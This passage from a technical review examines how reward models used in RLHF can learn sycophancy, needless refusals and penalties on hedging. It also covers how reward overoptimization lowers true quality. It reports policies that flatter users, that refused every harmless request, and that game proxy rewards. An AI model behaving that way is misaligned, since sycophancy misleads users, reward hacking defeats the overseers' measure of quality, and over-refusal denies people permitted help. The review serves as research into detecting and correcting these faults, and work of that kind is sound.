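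Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels without training any models on them, so their results don't show how often reward models learn this shortcut. They trained policies on scores from LLM judges, whose written instructions are another possible source of sycophancy. They first searched for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

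For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with criteria that emphasised the value and another with criteria that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The copy trained on the value did so more often in all 20 pairs. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was positive for some and negative for others. A developer who asks a judge to reward kindness can thus create a small reward for sycophancy without any raters, at least when the criteria define kindness as agreement.

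### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues asked at what stage of training language models become sycophantic. They chose three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published versions from each stage. The "base" version has only learned to predict text. Instruction training then teaches the model to imitate written answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the preferred answer in each pair it is shown.

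The table gives scores on three benchmarks, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question under pressure. The opinion test, by Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with the user's stated views, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT's score averages measures of emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

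| Benchmark | Model | Base | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinion test | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinion test | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinion test | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
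| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training increased the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change over all nine was +0.3 points. The ELEPHANT scores had already risen by 27 to 35 points between the base version and the end of instruction training, so emotional validation and related behaviors seem to come mainly from the answers these models learned to imitate. The largest increase late in training, from 81.8% to 93.5% for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, followed a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers and doesn't use preferences.

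These results show that a sycophantic assistant is weak evidence of a sycophantic reward model. They provide less evidence about reward models themselves, because in all three preference stages the developers used direct preference optimisation or a variant of it, which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same pairs could have had a different effect.

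Yang and colleagues also found some support for the explanation based on raters. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly the training data activated it. In the preference data for all three models, preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones, so the pairs seem to select for something like agreement. But instruction data activated it about as strongly on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples.

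The direction may partly reflect tone, because the datasets that activated it most contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad". Yang and colleagues also say they can't rule out that preferences influenced the instruction data too, because chatbots that had been through preference training wrote much of it.

### When the reward model knows the answer

A reward model may favour a user's mistake because it cannot identify the correct answer. To separate this from flattery, *One Bias After Another* first had each of its five reward models score the possible answers to a question with no suggestion from the user, and kept only the questions on which the correct answer scored highest. It then added a right or a wrong suggestion to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

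The first three rows of the table show imaginary reward models for comparison.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: ignores suggestions | 0% | 100% |
| Imaginary: always agrees | 100% | 100% |
| Imaginary: always disagrees | 0% | 0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
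| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Failing to follow a correct suggestion also counts as an error, because the reward model had already scored that answer highest and the user's agreement is no reason to lower the score. If only wrong suggestions counted, a reward model that always contradicted the user would get a perfect result, and a policy trained on it would learn to tell users they were wrong even when they were right.

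The two columns also show that the models have different faults. The AllenAI model almost never rejects a right suggestion but accepts most wrong ones, as a reward model with a strong bias toward agreement would. DeBERTa follows right and wrong suggestions about equally often. In 40% of cases it abandons a correct answer that the user has endorsed, which a bias toward agreement can't explain. Some of its correct choices may have been lucky guesses that any change to the prompt could reverse. Replacing the suggestion with an irrelevant sentence would show how much of each rate comes from this instability.

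Only the user's message changes in this test, so differences in the answers' warmth can't explain the results. But the test covers only agreement with claims on questions with known answers.

The three Skywork models share a training procedure, yet they accept wrong suggestions at rates from 23.7% to 43.1%. Raters can't explain a difference between reward models trained the same way, so the underlying language model must matter. The smallest model accepts the most wrong suggestions, possibly because it is less confident about the facts. The comparison isn't exact, though, because each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly, so the question sets differ.

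### Separating raters from training

Current evidence suggests that raters and training both put flattery into the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, which points to the raters. The differences among the Skywork models point to training, as does the wide range of results on the RewardHackBench pairs in which the worse answer is slanted to suit the user's wishes. To measure each contribution, a developer would have to vary the raters and the training separately.

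*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that people who label answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters, because a person with a false belief tends to prefer the answer that agrees with it. The 23.4-point margin in Chatbot Arena fits this idea, since people there vote on their own conversations. But over all claims HH-RLHF had the larger margin, and the datasets differ in many ways besides their raters. A fair test would have both groups label the same pairs, then train identical reward models on the two sets of labels. If the model trained on the prompt writers' labels rewarded agreement with false claims more often, the difference would come from the raters.

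To isolate the effect of training, a developer could use labels free of sycophancy, where the agreeing answer always wins if the user's claim is true and the correction always wins if it is false. A reward model that still preferred agreement with false claims on new prompts would have acquired the error in training. The developer could then vary the share of true claims. If 80% were true, a reward model that couldn't recognise false claims would learn that agreement wins 80% of the time. With an equal mix, it would learn no preference. If the error shrank as the mix became more even, rebalancing the data would be a cheaper remedy than replacing the raters.

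To test for flattery separately, a designer could add the same compliment to correct and incorrect answers, then have raters and a reward model compare each version with the original. If raters were indifferent to the compliment but the reward model scored answers higher with it, the bias would come from training. If both favoured the compliment, the developer would have to decide whether complimenting the user in a correct answer does any harm. The incorrect answers would show whether the compliment can also make up for a mistake.

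## Refusal templates: are needless refusals rewarded?

Unlike padding or empty praise, a refusal is sometimes the best response. A refusal slice therefore needs harmful requests, where the refusal should score higher than a compliant answer, as well as harmless ones, where it should score lower.

### Testing both kinds of request

The harmless requests have to look harmful, because few reward models would favour refusing to name the capital of France. Several slices take them from XSTest, a 2023 collection of 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe ones. One safe prompt asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. For each request x, the designer compares an answer with a refusal:

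$$g(x) = r(x, \text{answer}) - r(x, \text{refusal})$$

The gap g, the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing, should be positive for harmless requests and negative for harmful ones. If a reward model scores refusals higher regardless of the request, g is lower on every request, which improves results on the harmful requests and worsens them on the harmless ones.

In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built 404 pairs from XSTest, 250 with safe prompts and 154 with unsafe ones. For each prompt, they read answers from several language models and picked one that complied and one that refused. If no model had refused a safe prompt, they used "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." as the refusal. They left out 46 unsafe prompts because no model had complied, which may have removed some of the most obviously harmful requests.

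The table shows some of their results, with two imaginary reward models for comparison.

| Reward model | Prefers the refusal when the request is harmful | Prefers the answer when the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: always prefers refusals | 100% | 0% |
| Imaginary: always prefers answers | 0% | 100% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100% | 87.2% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 91.6% | 56.8% |
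| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2% | 94.8% |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 51.3% | 92.4% |

Even in 2024, not all reward models preferred needless refusals. Starling and ArmoRM did well on both halves. UltraRM and Zephyr tended to prefer answers, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. Qwen tended to prefer refusals, including for 58.4% of the harmless requests.

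Qwen and StableLM, the two that leaned towards refusals, are chat models trained by direct preference optimisation. For these models, the test scores an answer by how much more probable it became during that training, so their results are weaker evidence about ordinary reward models.

RewardBench's other 336 safety pairs contain only requests that a model should refuse. A reward model that always preferred refusals could therefore be right on 490 of the 740 safety pairs, or 66%, so the combined figure is a poor measure of needless refusals.

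Refusals and answers also can't be matched as closely as padded and plain answers can, because a refusal has to leave out the information in the answer and usually differs in length and tone as well. Testing both harmful and harmless requests partly makes up for this, since a reward model that scored refusals higher for being short would fail on the harmless ones. But Lambert and colleagues added their stock sentence only to the harmless half, where it is always the wrong choice. A reward model that gave that sentence a low score regardless of the request would do better on this half.

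### Writing harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest's handwritten prompts soon became easy for newer chatbots. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of the 250 safe ones. It automated prompt writing to produce a larger and harder set.

OR-Bench used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, to write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. After duplicates were removed, the same model turned each request into five harmless ones that a chatbot might still refuse. Early attempts mostly moved the crime into a film or added the word "legal", so later instructions prohibited both and included better examples. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each new prompt was safe.

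The resulting dataset has 80,000 prompts that a chatbot should answer. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that were each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts helps identify chatbots that avoid needless refusals by answering everything. Across 32 chatbots, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones (rank correlation 0.89).

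In a check against expert labels, the three models' vote approved 96% of safe prompts and 16% of harmful ones. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of the approved ones would be harmful, or about 1,400 in a set of 80,000. Cui and colleagues put the initial share below a tenth, so the true number should be lower. However, the hard subset contains only prompts that several chatbots refused, so these mistakes could be more common there, and a refusal might sometimes be correct.

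OR-Bench contains prompts but no answer pairs, so it tests policies rather than reward models. To turn it into a slice, a designer would have to add an answer and a refusal to each prompt and check that the answer is safe and useful.

Another test of policies shows why the prompts need to be harmless as well as likely to be refused. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts in 32 categories of request that leading chatbots typically refuse. It counts a refusal as correct in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, and as a failure in the other 29. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode and GPT-5 scored 11.3, where a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. But RefusalBench's developers chose the categories because chatbots refuse them, which doesn't make the requests harmless. The difference between the two models may therefore reflect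 different rules about what to refuse rather than needless caution.

### Plain answers against elaborate refusals

RM-Bench, which varies correctness and style independently, includes 157 harmless requests and 284 harmful ones. For the harmless requests, Liu, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both the helpful answer and the refusal, giving it an over-cautious system prompt for the refusal. For the harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. In the hard comparisons, where the wrong response is the more elaborate one, a reward model may have to choose between a short helpful answer and a long, formatted refusal.

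Liu, Bo and colleagues, who built RewardHackBench, report the hard scores of eight reward models.

| Reward model | Prefers the refusal when the request is harmful | Prefers the answer when the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 97.3% | 86.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 79.2% |
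| RM-Mistral (7B) | 88.6% | 60.7% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 91.9% | 57.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 98.4% | 86.0% |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 95.7% | 51.8% |

All eight reward models did better on the harmful requests than on the harmless ones, by between 11 and 48 percentage points. Three, including the largest, were close to chance on the harmless requests, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. With 157 harmless requests, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so the smaller InternLM2 model's 44.6% isn't clearly worse than chance.

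These results could reflect a preference for refusals, for elaborate presentation, or for both. The remaining RM-Bench comparisons help separate the two preferences, because in them the wrong response is no more elaborate than the right one. The larger InternLM2 model averaged 86.5% over all nine safety comparisons. Its two hard scores average 80% when weighted by the number of requests, so it must have averaged about 90% on the other six comparisons. Even if it made no mistakes on harmful requests in those six, it must have preferred the helpful answer for at least 71% of the harmless ones. Its score on harmless requests was therefore at least 19 points lower when the refusal was more elaborate than the helpful answer.

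The same calculation gives FsfairX at least 81%, compared with 57.3% on the hard comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 gets at least 90%, compared with 86.0%, so style may have affected it much less. These estimates are rough because they combine results from two papers, and those results don't match exactly. For the same Skywork model, one paper reports a hard score of 28.4% in mathematics and the other reports 36.8%.

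Elaborate style thus explains a good part of the failures on harmless requests, at least for InternLM2 and FsfairX, but not why the same reward models did so well on harmful requests, where the wrong response was also more elaborate. They may score refusals of harmful requests so far above compliant responses that formatting can't make up the difference.

The way RM-Bench shortens its answers probably adds to the difference. Across both kinds of request, the preferred responses average 385 tokens in the formatted version and 25 in the short one. A one-sentence summary of a helpful answer loses most of the help, while a refusal cut to one sentence is still complete. A reward model that rewards information could therefore reasonably score the short answer lower, but this wouldn't justify preferring a response that withholds help altogether. A designer could remove this effect by keeping the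 full answer in both versions and changing only the formatting.

### Do LLM judges prefer refusals?

A developer who uses an LLM judge to label preference data may build the judge's bias for or against refusals into the data. *CARMO* (2024) reports four language models' scores on *RewardBench*'s XSTest pairs, which give some evidence of this bias in judges from 2024.

| Judge | Prefers the refusal when the request is harmful | Prefers the answer when the request is harmless |
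|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4 | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.6% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.8% | 98.0% |

Three of the four judges made more mistakes on harmful requests than on harmless ones, so they leaned slightly towards answering. Newer judges may behave differently.

A judge's prompt can also make the test much easier. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prints separate grading instructions for the two halves of XSTest. The instructions tell the judge to require a refusal and penalise any compliance on harmful requests, and to penalise unnecessary refusals on harmless ones. A judge with these instructions only has to recognise a refusal, whereas a judge labelling ordinary preference data also has to decide whether the request calls for one.

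Judges may disagree about that decision. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a safety checker for OR-Bench but found it too conservative and less likely to agree with the other models. If a judge this conservative labelled a preference dataset, more of the preferred answers could be needless refusals.

These results don't show whether judges favour refusals more than users do, because the benchmark's designers, not users, decided which response was correct. Testing this would require users and judges to compare the same pairs of responses. Harmless requests would be more informative than harmful ones, since a person who asks for bomb-making instructions may prefer to receive them, and a good judge should disagree.

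### When the training data rarely rejects a refusal

The clearest evidence that training can make a reward model favour needless refusals comes from an experiment in OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines three kinds of ideal response. A hard refusal, used for requests such as those for criminal advice, briefly apologises and says that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used when someone may be at risk of self-harm, also declines but responds with empathy. For harmless requests, the model should comply.

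The researchers compared two ways of teaching these rules. In one, annotators familiar with the rules rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. A good hard refusal received a 7, a judgemental or wordy one received less, and forbidden content received a 1. The researchers turned these ratings into comparisons and added them to a much larger set of helpfulness preferences, where they made up about 1% of the data.

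The first policy trained on the resulting reward model refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparison data. They had asked annotators for varied responses but hadn't specified how often a harmless request should come with a bad refusal. Only a third of the harmless requests had a bad refusal, and the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. If a reward model ignored the request and learned only that refusals win three comparisons in four, it would score them ln 3, or 1.1 points, above other responses.

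To correct the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next policy no longer refused everything. The fix didn't require more careful raters, so the extreme result fits the shortcut view better than the rater view. The reward model could score needless refusals highly even if the annotators didn't favour them.

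The original reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, which was apparently enough to make the policy refuse everything. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a needless refusal costs 0.1 points, answering a harmful request costs 2 points, and the policy can't be certain which kind of request it has received. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, refusing earns the higher expected reward when

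$$2p > 0.1(1-p)$$

Refusing has the higher expected reward whenever p, the probability that the request is harmful, exceeds about 5%. A reward model with these scores would pass every pair in a two-sided slice, because it ranks the correct response higher. But a policy trained on it would refuse any request with more than a slight chance of being harmful. If a needless refusal lowered the score by a full point, the threshold would rise to 33%. The designer of a refusal slice should therefore report the average score gap for each kind of request as well as the number of pairs passed.

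### Grading the refusal itself

Mu and colleagues' other method sets the size of these gaps more directly. A language model checks each response for simple properties, such as whether it apologises, refuses, judges the user or provides the requested help. The total reward adds these to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

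Each φᵢ is a feature based on the checks, such as the estimated probability that the response contains an apology, and wᵢ is its weight. To choose the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. For each pair with a known order, the fitting minimises

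$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

This loss is zero only when the better response scores at least one point higher. A needless refusal that scores just below a helpful answer therefore still adds to the loss, though a test of order alone would count the pair as correct.

Grading refusals in this way also reveals mistakes that a test comparing refusals only with harmful answers would miss, such as favouring refusals that lecture the user. The reward model trained only on helpfulness barely distinguished ideal refusals from flawed ones, or either kind from forbidden content.

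The researchers then trained policies with each reward and had people familiar with the rules evaluate them.

| Reward used in training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and corrected human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Even after the correction, the policy trained on human safety data refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 2% for the policy trained only on helpfulness. The corrected policy refused 4.5% of XSTest's safe prompts, so using that test alone would have made the problem look much smaller. The rule-based reward avoided most of the needless refusals but allowed some unsafe content.

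A reward for safety alone creates the same incentive to refuse. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a policy on harmful prompts with a reward that rises as its final answer becomes less harmful. A refusal can earn nearly the maximum reward on every such prompt. To keep the policy from learning strict refusal, they mixed in harmless prompts and rewarded helpful answers. As in the OpenAI experiment, the training needed examples in which refusing was the wrong choice.

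### The stock sentence and the reason

A typical refusal combines a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason for declining. The two may have different effects. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separates them in an experiment on policies, not reward models, and shows how repeated wording can lead a language model to refuse harmless requests.

They fine-tuned language models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests contained the stock statement, a reason, or both. They then measured how often each model complied with new requests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including those on two sets of harmful requests.

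| Training responses to harmful requests | Complies with safe XSTest requests | Complies with harmful requests in AdvBench | Complies with harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Stock statement and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |

Leaving out the statement greatly reduced needless refusals but slightly increased harmful compliance on one of the two tests. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern, complying with 49% of the safe requests after training on both parts and 75% after training on reasons alone. Moving the statement from the beginning of the response to the end also helped, raising Llama's compliance from 39% to 60%.

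The reasons worked best when they named the danger in the request. Llama complied with 80% of the safe requests after training on such reasons, compared with 66% after training on general ones. Kim and Kim conclude that stock statements encourage a model to associate refusal with alarming words rather than with what the user wants.

A reward model could learn the same association from preferred refusals that repeat a stock sentence, but this experiment doesn't test that. To find out, a designer could score three responses to each harmful and harmless request: the stock sentence with a reason, the reason alone, and a helpful answer. If adding the stock sentence raised the score on harmless requests, the reward model would be rewarding the template itself. RewardBench and RM-Bench can't show this because their pairs compare whole refusals with whole answers.

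### Hedges, another kind of caution

Reward models don't reward every cautious phrase. *One Bias After Another* tested the same five reward models as in its experiments on length and sycophancy, this time with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four sets covering general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. The Stanford group argued that a reward model capable of answering them should rank the possible responses in this order:

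1. the correct answer, stated directly
2. the correct answer with the hedge
3. a wrong answer with the hedge
4. a wrong answer, stated directly

All five reward models tended to prefer a wrong answer without the hedge to a correct answer with it. When *One Bias After Another* added the hedge to the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A hedged correct answer could reasonably score slightly lower than an unhedged one, since it gives the user less certainty, but it shouldn't score below a wrong answer. This preference resembles the hedge-stripping failures in RewardHackBench, although here the added phrase is always the same.

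The smallest Skywork model was included in both this test and the RM-Bench comparisons. It scored an elaborate refusal above a plainer answer on about half of the harmless requests, but it also penalised the hedge, so a general bias towards cautious language can't explain why it favoured those refusals. It may have learned to associate refusals with safety and expressions of doubt with poor answers.

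A designer should score hedges and safety refusals separately. A reward model that penalises admissions of uncertainty could train a policy to guess confidently when it doesn't know an answer, even if the reward model also encourages the policy to refuse harmless requests about dangerous-sounding topics. A slice that mixed hedges and refusals could show almost no average bias because the two errors offset each other.

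## Do slice scores predict what a trained policy does?

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) say the gold standard for evaluating a reward model is to do a full run of reinforcement learning with it and test the resulting language model, but that this is too expensive for routine use. This is partly why developers use slices, which need only the reward model and a few hundred pairs. Whether a slice can replace the full run depends on how closely the slice's answers resemble those the policy will write.

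### Answers in the test and answers after training

A slice score, such as the gold-preference rate, describes a reward model's performance on the audit distribution, the designer's fixed set of prompts and answers. The developer wants to know the average true quality q of the answers that the policy gives after optimisation against r:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x)}\big[q(x, y)\big]$$

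These answers form the policy-induced distribution, which depends on r because a different reward model would produce a different policy. The audit distribution, however, stays the same for every reward model the developer tests.

In an invented example, a designer builds a flattery slice by adding an opening compliment to plain answers. The reward model scores each answer 0.2 points lower with the compliment than without it, so it passes every pair. However, it gives high scores to answers that repeatedly tell the user they are right, and the slice contains no answers of this kind.

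| Answer | Score | True quality | Share before training | Share after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 18% |
| Opening compliment | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9% | 0.2% |
| Constant flattery | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1% | 82% |

The average score rises from 0.99 to 1.49, and the average quality falls from 0.99 to 0.76. The reward model would still pass every pair in the slice. Opening compliments have almost disappeared from the policy's answers, so a developer who looked only for those would conclude that training had reduced flattery.

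Wang and colleagues describe the general pattern in which strong optimisation moves a policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

### A rising score and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward, which they could then track throughout training. They used the model to label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

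The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and the gold score is set to zero at the start. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the penalty coefficient). Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later.

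The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/2β. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the gold score rises from 0.75 for the best of 6 answers to 1.00 for the best of about 150, then falls back to 0.75 for the best of about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores.

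The fall in quality matters for slices because random scoring errors alone would not normally cause it. Suppose a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers that score one point higher then raises their expected quality by half a point, so selection never lowers expected quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that their results must involve other kinds of error or noise. Slices are designed to find systematic errors, such as a reward for padding that grows with length, which are one possibility.

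Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models that fit held-out comparisons equally well are equally robust to optimisation, even if one is larger and the other had more training data. Their setting was favourable, though, because the held-out comparisons used a policy's own answers and the gold model that labelled them also measured quality later. If the gold model had scored padded answers higher, padding would have counted as an improvement.

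How far a developer can safely optimise depends on the amount of preference data as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.6, and a million support about 9.9. Ten times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 14%. Optimising beyond the divergence the data supports can't raise the maximum gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

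Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. A slice score contains no information about K, so a reward model with the same score can help a lightly optimised policy and harm a heavily optimised one.

### Benchmark scores and best-of-N

Most studies that compare reward-model tests with later results use general benchmarks rather than slices. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the correct answer from four, so guessing gives 25%.

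RewardBench 2 scored 113 reward models on its benchmark and then used each for best-of-N selection. Tülu 3 generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and each reward model chose the answer to submit. The reward models' average benchmark scores and average test results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a similar relationship for RM-Bench, where reward models with higher scores led to larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

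Best-of-N results are easier to predict, because choosing among 16 answers keeps them close to what the starting policy already writes. The seven tests also mostly reward correct answers, as the benchmark does.

The 0.87 correlation may not hold for slices. The part of RewardBench 2 most like a slice is Focus, in which a language model slightly alters a prompt so that its answer misses what the user originally asked. Focus scores correlated less with the best-of-N results than the overall score did. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven tests directly measured the skill that Focus tests. The same problem would arise with a flattery slice, because a mathematics test can't show whether the selected answers flatter the user. To check what a slice predicts, a developer has to measure the trigger in the policy's answers.

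### Benchmark scores and reinforcement learning

Benchmark scores predicted results much less well when Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They trained Tülu 3 with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Low benchmark scores gave a rough indication of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

Some high-scoring reward models did badly in reinforcement learning. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found the same gap between best-of-N and reinforcement learning with other benchmarks. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model within their own training setup, rather than use the highest-scoring one.

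Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. Another reward model supplied the gold scores. The correlation between the reward models' ranking accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so a mismatch in prompts can't explain the weak correlation. But with only 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.8.

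Shang and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though some have little effect. Suppose a padded answer scores 1.7 and a better, plain answer scores 1.3, but the policy's answers to that prompt already average 2.0. Reinforcement learning generally makes answers with below-average scores less common, so the policy is unlikely to move towards the padded one. Shang and colleagues therefore changed the measure to count a mistake only if the worse answer also scores above the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted results better, although its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

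They also proved that errors on answers the starting policy rarely gives have little effect over a limited period of training. This guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues, so it is compatible with the flattery example, in which an answer grew from 1% to 82% by the end point of optimisation. In their experiments, giving less weight to pairs of improbable answers did not consistently improve prediction.

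Part of the weak correlation in other studies comes from comparing reward models that are too similar. *R-Align* (2026) tested generative reward models, which write a rationale before they choose an answer. Their accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with results after reinforcement learning, depending on the benchmark. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict from. A score based on both the answer and the rationale had a correlation of 0.947 on the same benchmark. This suggests that two reward models can be equally accurate for different reasons, and that those reasons affect training.

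Frick and colleagues report that, among the top models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with results after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation overall, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different policies. An accuracy score may therefore help a developer reject a poor reward model but not choose between good ones.

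Changing a test's design can make its scores better predictors of policy performance. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that scores on its own benchmark correlate strongly with the performance of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlate only weakly. It recommends comparing the correct solution with several wrong ones and keeping them similar in form. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also found that, on a fixed budget, adding answers to each prompt improved prediction more than adding prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, claims a higher correlation with performance than other benchmarks under both best-of-N and PPO.

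These findings support some features of slices. Matched pairs already keep the two answers similar, and a designer could easily compare a plain answer with several padded ones of different lengths. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic tests, which focus on a reward model's shortcomings, predict later performance better than averages do. But Kim et al. (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, caution designers to treat the degree of over-optimisation as a tool for improving benchmarks, not as the end goal.

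### How far ordinary training raises hacking

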